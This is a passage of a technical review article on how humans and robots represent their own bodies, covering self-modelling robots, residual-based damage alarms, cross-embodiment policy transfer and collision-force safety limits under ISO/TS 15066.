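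The rubber hand illusion can make people feel that a fake hand is their own. In the original experiment, ten people looked at a rubber hand while a screen hid their own left hand. The experimenter stroked the rubber hand and the hidden hand with brushes at the same time. After ten minutes, people reported that they seemed to feel the touch of the brush they could see, and eight of the ten described the rubber hand as their own without prompting.

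A second experiment measured where people thought their hidden hand was. With their eyes closed, they slid their right index finger along an edge under the table until it seemed level with the left one. After the stroking, the position they chose had moved 23 mm towards the rubber hand. When the strokes were slightly out of time, it moved 13 mm away. This change in where people feel their hand to be is called proprioceptive drift. *What's up with the rubber hand illusion?* (NeuroBanter, 2020) treats drift separately from the feeling of ownership, for which the evidence is people's own reports.

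The rubber hand illusion has also contributed to the dispute over body schema and body image. Fast movements with or towards the stroked hand resist the illusion, which suggested that it alters the body image but not the body schema. But Kammers, Kootker and colleagues (2009), in *How many motoric body representations can we grasp?*, found that people grasped differently depending on whether the rubber hand's grip was wide or narrow. The illusion therefore affects at least one kind of action as well as perception.

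Hoffmann's distinction between a body model and a body state is more useful for robots. The model contains lasting facts such as limb lengths, while the state is the current posture. He treats many illusions mainly as errors in estimating the state, although the model may also change. On this view, the rubber hand changed the estimated position of a hand, while the grabber changed the represented length of an arm.

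A robot can confuse a change in its body with a sensor error. Suppose its gripper is 60 cm from the shoulder and the forearm is at right angles to the line between them. A forearm 2 cm longer than expected then shifts the gripper from its expected position by almost the same distance as a 2° error in the shoulder reading, and in the same direction. When the arm is straight, the longer forearm shifts the gripper outwards, while the shoulder error shifts it sideways. Software that corrects the shoulder reading when the forearm length is wrong will fix the error in the first posture but add one in the second.

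### Phantom limbs and prostheses

A prosthesis differs from the original limb in length and weight and lacks its natural sensors. The nervous system may also continue to represent the missing limb. *When the body changes faster than the brain* describes how amputees' phantom limbs led early researchers to propose that the brain has its own representation of the body. Some people born without a limb also experience phantoms, which Hoffmann takes as evidence that part of the body's basic layout may be innate.

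*The Embodiment of Objects* argues that the rubber hand illusion shows how an artificial object can become part of both the body image and the body schema. This makes it plausible that a prosthesis could feel like part of the body, but it is only indirect evidence about learning to control one, because the rubber hand stays still. The user of a prosthetic hand must learn how it moves and how firmly it grips. Without artificial sensation, they have to watch it, much as Waterman watches his limbs, or rely on what they feel where it attaches to the body. A robot whose new gripper lacks touch sensors has a similar shortage of information.

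### How much the body does without a model

The explanations so far assume that the nervous system models the body. In *Body schema or the body as its own best model*, Hoffmann (2022) argues that much skilled behaviour may not need an explicit model, because the body itself can serve in place of one. The idea adapts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's claim that the world is its own best model, since it is always up to date.

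Hoffmann's main biological example is the octopus, whose arms can bend almost anywhere. Researchers have found no map of the body in its central nervous system. It may reach by turning the base of an arm towards the target and sending a bend along the arm until the suckers touch something. If so, it doesn't need to know how long its arm is. In a simulation of the arm, the strength of the muscle signal and its travel time were enough to specify the extension. Hoffmann also cites a dead trout, which can move upstream in suitably placed vortices, and machines that walk down a ramp with no motors, sensors or controller.

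De Vignemont had earlier held nearly the opposite view, that no action can succeed without a representation of properties such as the size and strength of one's limbs. The octopus is a counterexample if this account of its reaching is right, but the account is speculative. An octopus also makes slower movements, possibly guided by feedback, when it steers an arm through a maze to food.

Human reaching is harder to explain without some kind of model. To touch an earlobe with eyes closed, a person needs information about the positions of both the ear and the hand. The mechanics of the arm alone can't explain why people in the force-field experiment pushed against a force that was no longer there, even in places where they had never felt it.

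Hoffmann accepts several limits to his argument. Nerve signals take time, so control by feedback alone is slow, and human reaching also needs commands prepared in advance. Without a model, engineers can offer few guarantees about performance. Solutions that rely on a particular body may not work on another, and his extreme example is the ramp-walking machine.

That last limit matters most for policy transfer. Suppose a gripper's soft fingers nudge each cup into line as they close. A policy trained with that gripper can succeed without precise alignment, so it is unlikely to learn it. Copying the policy to a robot with rigid fingers does not copy the correction that the soft fingers provided.

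### Where the comparison with robots fails

Each person learns about one continuous body, starting before birth. *Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots* (Nguyen, Georgie and colleagues, 2020) reports that a fetus starts to move at about seven or eight weeks of gestation and later touches its own mouth and feet. The body schema continues to develop after birth. Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi suggest that when infants flail their arms, they may be learning how forces move their arms.

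Later changes to the body are mostly gradual. Even weight-loss surgery changes the body's shape over months, while an engineer can copy a policy in seconds to an arm with a different number of joints. The force-field study altered only the forces on an arm that its volunteers, aged 24 to 39, had used all their lives. Their rapid recovery is evidence that people can adjust quickly to limited changes in a familiar body, but it does not show that a person, let alone a policy, could control an entirely unfamiliar one without practice.

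People also have touch sensors all over the skin, and pain can interrupt a harmful movement. Vallar notes that the neurologist Paul Schilder thought pain and control over the limbs played a special role in forming the body image. Many robot policies receive only camera images and joint readings, so if a robot's elbow presses against a shelf outside the cameras' view, the policy may have no input that identifies the contact as harmful.

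A policy with fixed weights and no memory will not recover gradually on a new body or show an after-effect when it returns to the old one. The human findings apply more directly to robots that update a self-model, and to policies with memory, such as the walking controller LocoFormer. Unlike with people, engineers can save these robots' settings for the old gripper and restore them when they refit it.

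## Experiments with robots that model their own bodies

Restoring a gripper's saved settings helps only if someone notices that the gripper has changed. A robot with a self-model can detect such a change on its own, because its sensor readings stop matching the model's predictions. In 2006, a team at Cornell University built a robot whose software could also work out the new shape of its body.

The robot had four legs, eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors. Its software started without a description of how the parts fitted together. It considered any flat arrangement of eight limbs, including chains and branching trees, and followed this procedure:

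1. The robot makes a random movement and records how its body tilts.
2. The software searches for 15 candidate self-models that would explain the recorded tilts. It varies the candidates at random, keeps those that fit and discards the worst.
3. It simulates many possible movements on all the candidates and picks the one on which their predictions disagree most.
4. The robot makes that movement, and the software repeats the search with the new reading included.
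5. After 16 movements, the software takes the most accurate model and searches in simulation for a way to walk with that body. The robot then tries it.

If two candidate models differed only in the length of the right leg, pushing down with that leg would tilt the two simulated bodies differently. A movement that keeps the leg off the ground would tilt both equally, so it couldn't show which model is correct.

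The software found the correct layout in 13 of 30 runs when it chose its own movements, compared with 7 and 8 for two versions that used random movements. With the best model from a successful run, the robot moved forward, though not exactly as far as predicted. The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. Starting from the old layout, the software estimated the leg's new length, which was 9.7 cm, with an average error of 2.2 cm. This rough estimate was good enough to produce a new gait. Learning to walk by physical trial and error would have taken hundreds or thousands of attempts.

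### Learning the body's shape from cameras

Tilt sensors give little information about where a robot's elbow is. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021), Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues used five depth cameras to teach a network the shape of a small WidowX arm. The cameras recorded the arm in 7,888 random poses, which took about eight seconds each and about 17 hours in total.

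The network takes a set of joint angles and the coordinates of any point, and returns the distance from that point to the robot's surface, which is zero if the point lies on the surface. Software can query many points to draw the arm in a pose it has never taken, or to check whether the arm would hit an obstacle. The predictions were accurate to about 1% of the workspace.

To detect damage, the software compares the predicted shape with what the cameras currently show. A prediction residual much larger than the original one indicates that something has changed. The software then searches for the joint angles that would make the predicted shape match the observed one:

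- If one inferred angle keeps differing from the commanded angle, that joint's motor has probably failed. When the researchers unplugged a motor, the inferred angle stayed near 90° whatever the command.
- If all the inferred angles match the commands but the shape is still wrong, the body itself has changed. This happened when the researchers attached a plastic stick to the end of the arm.

One 3D observation was enough to detect and classify either change. Relearning the shape took 50 new recordings and about eight minutes of training on one graphics processor. However, the procedure assumes that only these two kinds of change can occur, and only one at a time.

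### Clutter and other bodies

The system must also separate the robot from its surroundings in the camera images. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra, 2025) tested an existing method that finds the robot by its colour against a plain white background. The score was the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the total area they covered together. In front of leaves, pigeons or laboratory equipment, the colour method scored only 0.15 to 0.25. A network trained to recognise the robot scored 0.67 to 0.71, so roughly 30% of the combined area was still wrong.

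Poor images also reduce accuracy. When Rezvani and colleagues added blur, speckles or random variations in brightness, the error in the reconstructed shape rose three- to fivefold. Filtering the images brought the error almost back to its original level. But they used a different filter for each kind of corruption, so a robot in use would first have to identify what was wrong with its images.

A robot's own body is harder to pick out when a person or another robot is in view, because they also move. *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained to pick out a Unitree G1 humanoid from two silhouettes in each image. One network converts the robot's joint readings into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each silhouette. Training makes the list for the joint readings match the lists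 for silhouettes from the same moment better than those from other moments. Only the robot's own silhouette changes consistently with its joints, so the system learns to select it without labels.

The system was right in 99.7% of test images with a person and 99.5% of simulated images with an identical robot. General-purpose models did far worse when given the image and the joint angles. GPT-5.5 scored 43% and 62% on the two sets, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 63% and 59%. Guessing would give 50%. But the simulated pairs combined poses at random, so the results don't cover two identical robots making the same movements at the same time for the same job.

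The researchers then trained a self-model of the whole body on the selected silhouettes. To test the effect of labelling errors, they swapped some of the robot's silhouettes for the other figure's. On the same measure of overlap, the predicted shape scored 0.90 with all labels correct, 0.87 with 90% correct, 0.77 with 80% and 0.52 with 60%. Even mild mislabelling added "ghost" body parts where the other figure stood. Collision software that ignores anything classified as the robot's own body could then ignore part of a person.

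### Good pictures with the wrong joints

A self-model can reproduce camera images well and still misplace the gripper. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, demonstrated this with a model that represents each joint explicitly. It stores an axis ξ for every joint, which is the line the joint turns about, and calculates the position of a part by combining the turns in order from the base:

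T(q) = e<sup>ξ₁q₁</sup> e<sup>ξ₂q₂</sup> … e<sup>ξₙqₙ</sup>

Here q₁ to qₙ are the joint readings, and each factor is the rigid movement that one joint produces. To find the axes, the robot moves one joint at a time while an external camera tracks a marker on the gripper. The marker's movement then depends only on that joint's axis and angle. Ordinary images provide the data on the robot's appearance.

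On a real six-joint JAKA arm, the self-model's median error in predicting where the marker would be was 6.4 mm. A model that used the arm's nominal geometry, after calibration, had a median error of 11.7 mm. The self-model was more accurate in 13 of 15 poses. But it did not make reaching more accurate. On the 12 targets that the arm reached with both models, the median miss was 6.0 mm with the self-model and 4.8 mm with the nominal one. The experiment used a different program to calculate joint angles for each model, which may explain some of the difference. Feedback from the marker reduced the self-model's median miss from 6.2 to 4.3 mm over its 14 reachable targets.

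The researchers then compared two models of a simulated Franka arm that differed only in their joint axes. One had axes estimated from images, the other from measured gripper movements:

| Measure | Axes from images | Axes from gripper measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicted gripper position | 34.2 mm | 2.5 mm |
| Miss according to the model itself | about 0.03 mm | about 0.03 mm |
| Actual miss when reaching | 7.6 mm | 2.3 mm |
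| Placement error in pick-and-place | 19.2 mm | 3.2 mm |

The two models' images were almost equally good. They differed by 0.55 decibels in PSNR, a standard measure of how closely two images match, or about 13% in squared pixel error. The models' gripper errors, however, differed by a factor of 13.7. Changing the background from white to black gave the model with the larger gripper error the better image score.

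Joint errors can be hard to detect from images because some movements barely change how a robot looks. One of the Franka's links is nearly a plain cylinder, so it looks the same when it turns about its own axis. On a simulated four-legged robot, the wrong axes fitted the images better than the true ones at three of the 12 joints.

The model's own estimate of its positioning error doesn't reveal the problem either, because it measures how closely the software solved for the target using the assumed geometry. The estimate can be very small even when that geometry is wrong. Task success can also hide the problem. Both Franka models completed all 50 pick-and-place trials within the tolerances, even though one had six times the placement error of the other, and only an independent measurement of the gripper's position revealed this difference.

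### Shape, force and balance

Even a perfect model of a robot's shape leaves out mass. If a technician replaces a hollow tool with a solid one that looks identical but weighs a kilogram more, the predicted shape is still correct. However, the shoulder motor needs about 6 newton-metres of extra torque to hold the tool out 60 cm from the shoulder. On a humanoid, the heavier tool also shifts the centre of mass, which may be enough to make the robot fall.

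In the humanoid experiment, the robot used its self-model to bring its hand within 10 cm of a lamp, close enough to switch it on, in 44 of 50 attempts. It could also copy a person's whole-body poses with an average error of 3.6 cm, but only while an external support held it up. Chen, Gao and colleagues explain that standing requires predicting the effects of gravity and contact, and the self-model contains no physics.

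A self-model can predict forces if it learns from force measurements. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model for a soft robot wrist whose actuators are flexible plastic lattices. One network summarises possible damage to a lattice in three numbers. Another uses that summary and the lattice's measured deformation to predict three forces and three torques. After real damage, software runs the predictor for a range of typical damage states and finds the weighted combination that best matches a known force, such as the pull of a reference weight.

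Adapting the model to a change in the actuator took seconds of new data and reduced the error in its force predictions by 90%, according to Avtges and colleagues. They tested cuts, burns and glued repairs, treating a repair as another change for the model to learn. The quick adaptation relied on about six hours of earlier recordings from intact and damaged actuators of the same design, so it doesn't show whether the model could adapt as quickly to a new type of wrist.

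### Four ways self-predictions fail

These experiments contain, or at least suggest, four failures of self-prediction that call for different remedies.

- The model is out of date. Before relearning, the WidowX model still predicted an arm without the plastic stick. New recordings fix this, provided that something triggers the relearning.
- The model is accurate only near practised poses. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues found this in a network trained only to predict the gripper's position. Its errors grew on targets far from the training poses, while a network that had first learned the whole body's shape stayed much more accurate. An explicit joint model can extrapolate further because the equation holds at every angle, though the real JAKA arm kept each joint within 20° of zero in the reaching tests.
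- The software blames the world for an error in the body, or the reverse. If a longer tool keeps knocking over cups, software might conclude that the cups have moved. If someone bumps the camera, the robot's body seems to have changed. The WidowX procedure has no category for a moved camera, so it would have to misclassify it. A robot could check whether its fixed base also appears to have shifted, which a new tool would not cause.
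- The model gives a confident wrong answer. In simulated obstacle tests, the WidowX model judged 95 planned movements free of collisions, and three of them failed. The Cornell robot's 15 candidates offered some protection, since greater disagreement between them tended to go with greater error. But the correlation was only 0.43, and candidates that share a wrong assumption can all agree.

### How a residual alarm misses changes

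A robot can stop when a residual exceeds a threshold. The right threshold depends on how much the residual varies when nothing is wrong. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues give several examples of the gap after a change, too few to estimate how often the robot would stop unnecessarily.

Suppose the residual in gripper position averages 6 mm in normal use, with a standard deviation of 2 mm and a roughly bell-shaped distribution. These figures are invented, though the mean is close to the error on the JAKA arm. The robot checks the residual once a second and sounds an alarm if it exceeds 12 mm, which is three standard deviations above the mean. Each check has a 0.135% chance of a false alarm, so the 28,800 checks in an eight-hour day would produce about 39 false alarms, and operators would probably start to ignore them.

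Averaging 25 checks reduces the number of false alarms. If the errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 0.4 mm. A threshold of 7.6 mm, which is four of these standard deviations above the mean, produces a false alarm about once in 27 working days. The table shows how often each method misses a change in the body, assuming that the spread of the errors stays the same.

| Average residual after the change | Missed by one check (threshold 12 mm) | Missed by one average of 25 (threshold 7.6 mm) |
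|---|---|---|
| 7 mm | 99.4% | 93.3% |
| 8 mm | 97.7% | 15.9% |
| 10 mm | 84.1% | almost never |
| 16 mm | 2.3% | almost never |

When one check misses a change, a later one may still catch it. If the average residual rises to 10 mm, the single-check alarm will sound after about six seconds on average, but operators may mistake it for one of the day's many false alarms. Averaging the residual over several checks makes the alarm more reliable but delays it by up to 25 seconds, during which a fast arm can do a lot of damage.

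The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. A self-model that is less accurate on the left side of the table may have an average residual of 9 mm whenever the arm works there. Averaging would then produce repeated false alarms. Raising the threshold to stop them would hide small changes elsewhere. Separate thresholds for different regions could help, but they require recordings of normal operation from each region. A heavier tool may also fail to trigger a position alarm if the motors are strong enough to keep the arm on course.

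### Models that predict video

Some newer models predict what a robot's cameras will see. They can act as self-models because the robot appears in the images. They also predict the objects around it, which makes it harder to tell whether an error is in the prediction of the robot's body or its surroundings.

DreamZero, the model in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, takes recent images, joint readings and an instruction, and predicts about 1.6 seconds of video and commands together. The video shows only what the robot is about to attempt. Predicting what would happen if the robot did something else would require a forward model, which takes a proposed command as input and predicts its result.

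The paper reports that most failures came from errors in the predicted video, which the robot then carried out accurately. On a new body, the video could also be right and the commands wrong. For example, the video could show the gripper closing around the cup while the commands suit an arm of a different length. The mismatch would soon be visible in the real camera images. After each movement, DreamZero's software replaces its predicted images with the real ones, which stops errors from building up. It then discards the predicted images, although comparing them with the real ones would provide a residual.

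The paper reports few measurements on unseen bodies. It describes close agreement between video and movement after DreamZero adapted to a two-armed YAM robot, but gives no error rate for the predictions. Adding video of a YAM raised DreamZero's average progress on nine new tasks from 38% to 55%, but those tests used a familiar robot, not the YAM.

*DreamTrue* (2026) shows predicted video of a WidowX250 arm that was absent from its training data, without further tuning, but the evidence is a set of example images. In *Render the Robot, Generate the World*, Jangir, Mirakhor and colleagues (2026) trained one model on eight kinds of body, including human hands, and gave it a computer-drawn preview of the intended movement. The preview improved the model's predictions, but all eight bodies were in the training data. Drawing the preview also requires correct geometry and camera positions, so the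 model still depends on an accurate self-model.

In *Cross-Embodiment Robot Foundation World Models with Latent Actions*, Huang, Yenamandra and colleagues (2026) report results for a body that was missing from pretraining, a simulated pair of Franka arms with four-fingered hands. They first tuned their models on 7,265 recordings from that robot. A separate policy then proposed 500 movements, and each model predicted the resulting images. The robot executed the average of the three movements whose predicted outcomes looked most like a goal image.

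| Prediction model | Image match (PSNR) | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| None, average of all proposals | – | 17% |
| Trained only on the new robot | 22.1 dB | 18% |
| Pretrained with each body's own commands | 24.2 dB | 15% |
| Pretrained with a shared code for movements | 27.4 dB | 22% |

Pretraining with each body's own commands improved the images by two decibels but did not improve the success rate. The drop from 18% to 15% is within the variation between runs. The shared code, which a network infers from pairs of successive images, did better on both measures. A hand and a gripper that both move to the right receive similar codes. The shared code also helped more as Huang and colleagues added bodies to the pretraining data, but about four in five attempts still failed.

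### Damage is a smaller test than a new robot

Most self-model experiments change one part of a robot and keep the rest. The Cornell robot lost part of a leg, the WidowX had a dead motor or an added stick, and the soft wrist was cut, burned and repaired. *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) identifies lost or faulty legs on a known robot. These experiments are relevant to a bent link or a new tool, but they provide little evidence about replacing a six-joint arm with a seven-joint one.

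Chen and Tan used three quite different robots but fitted a new model to each, so they tested whether the method works on several bodies. Chen, Gao and colleagues used one type of humanoid, and Rezvani and colleagues collected 12,000 new images of their own printed arm. None of these studies moved a learned self-model from one robot to another. Only the video models of Huang and colleagues, *DreamTrue* and *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* were applied to a robot missing from their earlier training, and only *DreamTrue* did this without data from that robot.

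### Relearn the self-model or adapt the policy?

A robot whose body changes can correct its self-model or adapt its policy directly. Avtges and colleagues prefer self-models where they are feasible, because general planning and control software can use them for many tasks. They say direct adaptation gets excellent results on well-defined tasks. But it doesn't produce the force predictions that their wrist needs, and it often relies on the changed robot still resembling an earlier simulation. They are unclear about how much data self-modelling needs, describing it as data-efficient in one paragraph and data-hungry in the next.

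The Cornell robot needed only 16 movements to model its body. The damaged WidowX needed only 50 recordings, but the original WidowX model took thousands. The walking policy LocoFormer, which adapts through its memory, improved after five seconds of practice, but it had first trained on many simulated bodies.

A corrected self-model helps only if the robot's software uses it. When a policy outputs gripper poses, inverse kinematics can apply the new geometry immediately. A policy that outputs joint angles will keep sending angles suited to the old body unless a converter changes them, like the one Piseno and colleagues used. Neither inverse kinematics nor a converter helps a policy that fails because the new gripper looks unfamiliar. Adapting the policy can help with that, though what it learns on one task may not carry over to the next.

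Policies may also contain knowledge of the body without a separate self-model. Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026), in *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, trained simulated robots on several behaviours in turn and found a group of neurons that changed much less than the rest. Damaging this group hurt performance more than damaging an equal number of other neurons. If the group encodes the body, engineers might retrain it after a hardware change without retraining the skills. The researchers never changed a robot's body, so this remains untested.

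Both approaches need data from the changed robot, and collecting it can be risky. The Cornell algorithm picks the movement whose outcome is hardest to predict, which would be unsafe for a heavy arm near people. *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* avoids random movements because they could cause further damage. The damaged robots walk with their normal gait while a motion sensor records the result, and software compares it with simulations of probable kinds of damage. This is gentler, but it can only identify kinds of damage included in the simulations.

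Updating the self-model can also introduce an error. Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, reviewed safeguards for robots that keep learning after deployment and found that these safeguards largely fail to cover changes to the body and its model. If a robot relearns its shape after someone has bumped the camera, the new self-model will match the shifted images. The residual will return to normal and the alarm will stop, but the robot's estimate of its arm's position will be wrong.

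## Which transfer failures can injure people

An alarm that fails to go off becomes dangerous when the arm keeps working near people with a wrong estimate of where its elbow is. An arm that misses a cup and closes its gripper on air has failed at its task without harming anyone. Success rates are a poor guide to which failures can injure people, because they count the missed cup but may not reflect the wrong estimate at all.

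### What the robot does when transfer fails

Sorted by effect, transfer failures fall into six groups. A single trial can include more than one of them.

| Effect | Change in success rate | Energy involved | How easily people notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot doesn't move | Falls | Almost none | At once |
| The task fails without harm | Falls | Low | At once |
| The task succeeds, but with a harmful collision or grip | None | Depends on speed, mass and grip force | Only if someone looks for contact or measures it |
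| The motion becomes unstable | Usually falls | High, and growing until the arm reaches a limit | At once, but perhaps too late to react |
| The robot doesn't stop or let go | Often none | As much as the motors keep supplying | Only when someone needs it to stop |
| A wrong self-prediction keeps an alarm silent | Often none | None of its own | Rarely, without an independent measurement |

Energy largely determines how bad a collision can be. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so an arm that moves 2.5 times as fast as intended has about six times the energy. If each correction increases the error by 25% and corrections come at a fixed rate, the arm's speed also grows by 25% each time. After five corrections, the arm has about nine times its initial energy.

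Slow contact can also injure people, because the motors keep pushing. Suppose a wrong link length makes an arm aim 5 cm below the back of a person's hand, which is resting on a table. Of the two arms in the earlier table-top example, the soft one would press on the hand with 25 newtons and the stiff one with 150. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people, limits the force on this part of the body to 280 newtons for the first half-second and 140 after that, as reported in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022). The stiff arm is therefore within the limit at first but exceeds it if it keeps pressing for more than half a second. A gripper that closes on a finger and doesn't open again has the same problem of sustained force.

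Exposure depends on how often people are within the robot's reach, which parts of their bodies are there, and whether they can pull away. A robot behind a locked fence can thrash without injuring anyone, while one that hands people cups repeatedly has their fingers next to its gripper. A new body can change exposure even when the policy works well. Among the generated arms in *OmniAct*, one with a long reach can cover about four times as much floor as one with a short reach, so a person sitting outside the old arm's reach may be within the new one's.

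Easily detected failures are less likely to injure people because engineers can run the first tests with nobody nearby. Those tests will reveal an arm that doesn't move or misses every cup, and they will usually reveal the unstable motion of a badly mismatched arm. An arm just short of the instability threshold is harder to catch because it can pass the first tests and start to oscillate later.

Failure to move and harmless task failure mainly make a robot less useful, though a humanoid that stops moving its legs may fall on someone. Unstable motion can be the most violent failure. Harmful contact during a successful task, failure to stop, and an alarm that doesn't go off deserve at least as much attention, because a robot with these faults can pass its tests and be put to work among people.

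Ranking policies by success rate can easily reverse this order. A policy that never moves the new arm would score zero but be harmless. One that completes 95% of its tasks but strikes someone's forearm once in every 500 would hit a person about once every five days at 100 tasks a day. Some comparisons don't separate failed attempts from unsafe ones, as with the policies that scored no successes on the real OpenYAM.

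### The same speed with a heavier arm

A simple model shows how much a change of arm can matter in a collision. ISO/TS 15066 permits contact between robots and people in one of its modes of operation, provided that the force and pressure stay below a limit for each part of the body. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, part of the main safety standard for industrial robots, adopted the methods for this mode unchanged. They derive the peak force like this:

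1. Treat the arm as a single mass m<sub>R</sub> moving at speed v, and the part of the body it hits as a mass m<sub>H</sub> at rest. The soft tissue between them acts as a spring with stiffness k.
2. As the spring compresses, the arm slows down and the body part speeds up. Compression peaks when both move at the same speed.
3. At that moment the spring holds an energy of ½μv². Here μ is the reduced mass, m<sub>R</sub>m<sub>H</sub>/(m<sub>R</sub> + m<sub>H</sub>), which is always smaller than either mass.
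4. A spring that pushes with force F stores an energy of F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives

F = v√(μk)

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the specification's values for each body region. The chest has an effective mass of 40 kg, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and a force limit of 140 newtons. The specification calculates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the full mass of the tool and whatever it holds.

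The middle 90% of *OmniAct*'s generated arms weigh between 3.9 and 18.3 kg. If all of that mass moves and the arms carry no tool, the effective masses at those two limits are 1.95 and 9.15 kg. The table gives the peak force for each at one metre a second.

| Contact at 1 m/s | 3.9 kg arm | 18.3 kg arm |
|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to move back | 216 N | 431 N |
| Chest, with a 2 kg tool on the arm | 300 N | 467 N |
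| Hand, free to move back | 186 N | 206 N |
| Hand, trapped against a table | 382 N | 828 N |

Replacing the light arm with the heavy one doubles the force on the chest, even if the policy sends the same gripper path. For contacts shorter than half a second, the specification allows at least twice the sustained limit, or 280 newtons for the chest. The light arm stays below that, but the heavy arm exceeds it by about half and would have to slow to 0.65 metres a second to comply.

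Adding a tool can have a similar effect to changing the arm. The rule counts a tool's full mass but only half of the arm's, so a 2 kg tool adds as much effective mass as 4 kg of arm. This raises the light arm's force above 280 newtons.

The choice of arm hardly matters when the hand is free to move, because the hand is so light that either arm pushes it aside. But Zanella and colleagues treat a trapped body part as having infinite mass, which leaves only the robot's mass in the formula. The heavy arm then exerts four times the force it would on a free hand. A new arm can therefore be more dangerous than an old one of the same weight if its elbow or gripper comes closer to a wall or table.

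It is less clear which limit applies to a trapped hand. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper named after the specification, gives four interpretations of the specification's rules for a brief impact on a body part that can't move away. At 0.25 metres a second, the heavy arm would press on a trapped hand with a peak force of 207 newtons, which is within the limit for brief contact but above the limit for sustained contact.

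A wrong speed can matter more than a wrong mass. If a policy commands the light arm to move at 0.4 metres a second, the modelled force on the chest is 86 newtons. On a heavy arm where a scale error multiplies the speed by 2.5, the same command produces a modelled force of 431 newtons, five times as much.

The model only roughly estimates the actual force. An arm's effective mass depends on its pose and the direction of the impact, and *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) finds that the simple rule often overestimates this mass by a lot. Zanella and colleagues point out that the rule can also underestimate it in some poses, which would make the calculated speed limit unsafe. A more exact calculation uses the arm's Jacobian and mass distribution, so it depends on a correct model of the body and load.

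The limits concern pain more than injury. They rest partly on a study that pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure became painful, so exceeding a force limit does not mean a rib will break. Pressure is also limited, so a gripper with a narrow edge can be unacceptable at a force that a rounded one could safely apply. Halving the contact area halves the speed that the pressure limit allows.

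The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 makes this kind of reassessment hard to avoid. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", since an arm's safety depends on its tool, task and surroundings. Class I robots have a mass of at most 10 kg, a maximum force of 50 newtons and a maximum speed of 250 millimetres a second. All others are Class II and need more reliable safety functions. The 18.3 kg arm is too heavy for Class I at any speed. But the standard excludes consumer products for the home and service robots for the public, so it wouldn't apply to a household robot running the same policy.

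### One gripper path on eleven arms

The formula gives the force of a collision but not how often collisions happen. *EmbodiSteer* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) counted collisions on nine simulated arms and two real ones. It is the only one of the four main safety experiments discussed here that ran a policy on different arms.

For the real-robot tests, people used a handheld gripper to record 200 demonstrations of each of three tasks: moving blocks from a bowl to a cup, putting flowers in a vase, and moving a banana from a pen holder to a cup. The policy learned from these where to move the gripper, with no data about an arm. Wang and colleagues ran it on a UR5 and a Franka Panda, with 10 unobstructed and 10 obstructed trials of each task on each robot.

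The policy succeeded in 49 of 60 trials without obstacles and 25 of 60 with them. The robot hit an obstacle in 58 of the 60 obstacle trials, so at least 23 of the 25 successes included a collision. The robot could still complete its task after a collision because the real obstacles could fall over or slide aside. If the robot hit a person's arm, the arm might also move aside, and the trial would still count as a success.

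Wang and colleagues then added a method that accounts for the arm's body. The policy produces a path by refining random noise in 16 steps. After each step, the software uses the target robot's Jacobian to convert the change into joint movements. It represents the arm as a set of spheres and calculates their distance to the obstacles. If the arm comes within a margin of 5 to 10 cm of an obstacle, the software adjusts the joints while changing the gripper's path as little as possible. This reduced collisions from 58 to 4 in 60 trials and raised successes to 47, almost as many as without obstacles.

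The simulated arms all carried the same gripper and wrist camera, which makes differences between them easier to attribute to the arms. Averaged over three tasks, the unguided policy collided in 57.6% of episodes, and the guided one in 11.5%. The averages hide large differences. These are the results of the unguided policy on a task that involves turning on a tap:

| Arm | Success without obstacles | Success with obstacles | Collisions with obstacles |
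|---|---|---|---|
| xArm6 | 99% | 26% | 89% |
| Sawyer | 95% | 80% | 29% |
| iiwa7 | 87% | 66% | 28% |
| Panda | 81% | 23% | 94% |

With obstacles present, the xArm6 collided three times as often as the Sawyer, though a developer who tested only in a clear space would prefer the xArm6. The policy, gripper and task were the same, so the likely cause is the space each arm's links and elbow take up while the gripper follows its path. The guidance didn't help the Rizon4, which collided in 88% of episodes on this task both with and without it.

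These tests are good evidence that the rest of the arm can move dangerously even when the gripper follows a successful path. They are weaker evidence about injury, because Wang and colleagues counted any contact as a collision, however light, and did not report forces. The obstacles were stationary boxes, not people, and the software already had their size and position. The policy had also never learned to avoid obstacles, so some of the collisions would presumably have happened on any arm.

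On a simulated coffee-making task, small random errors in the obstacle data raised the guided policy's collision rate from 2.8% of episodes with exact data to 6.8%. The errors were about 10 mm in the obstacles' position and size and 3° in their orientation. An error in the robot's own dimensions should have a similar effect, because the software compares those dimensions with the obstacle data. The 5 cm error in forearm length from the earlier example would use up the smallest safety margin.

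### Successful tasks that broke a safety rule

Unsafe success is also common when the robot stays the same. In *SafeStage*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four policies on 97 simulated tasks, all with a Franka Panda and a Robotiq gripper. Each task has at least one safe solution and one tempting unsafe one. In one task, the robot must move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle stands on the can. Moving the can straight away makes the bottle fall, but an ordinary success check only tests whether the can reaches the plate.

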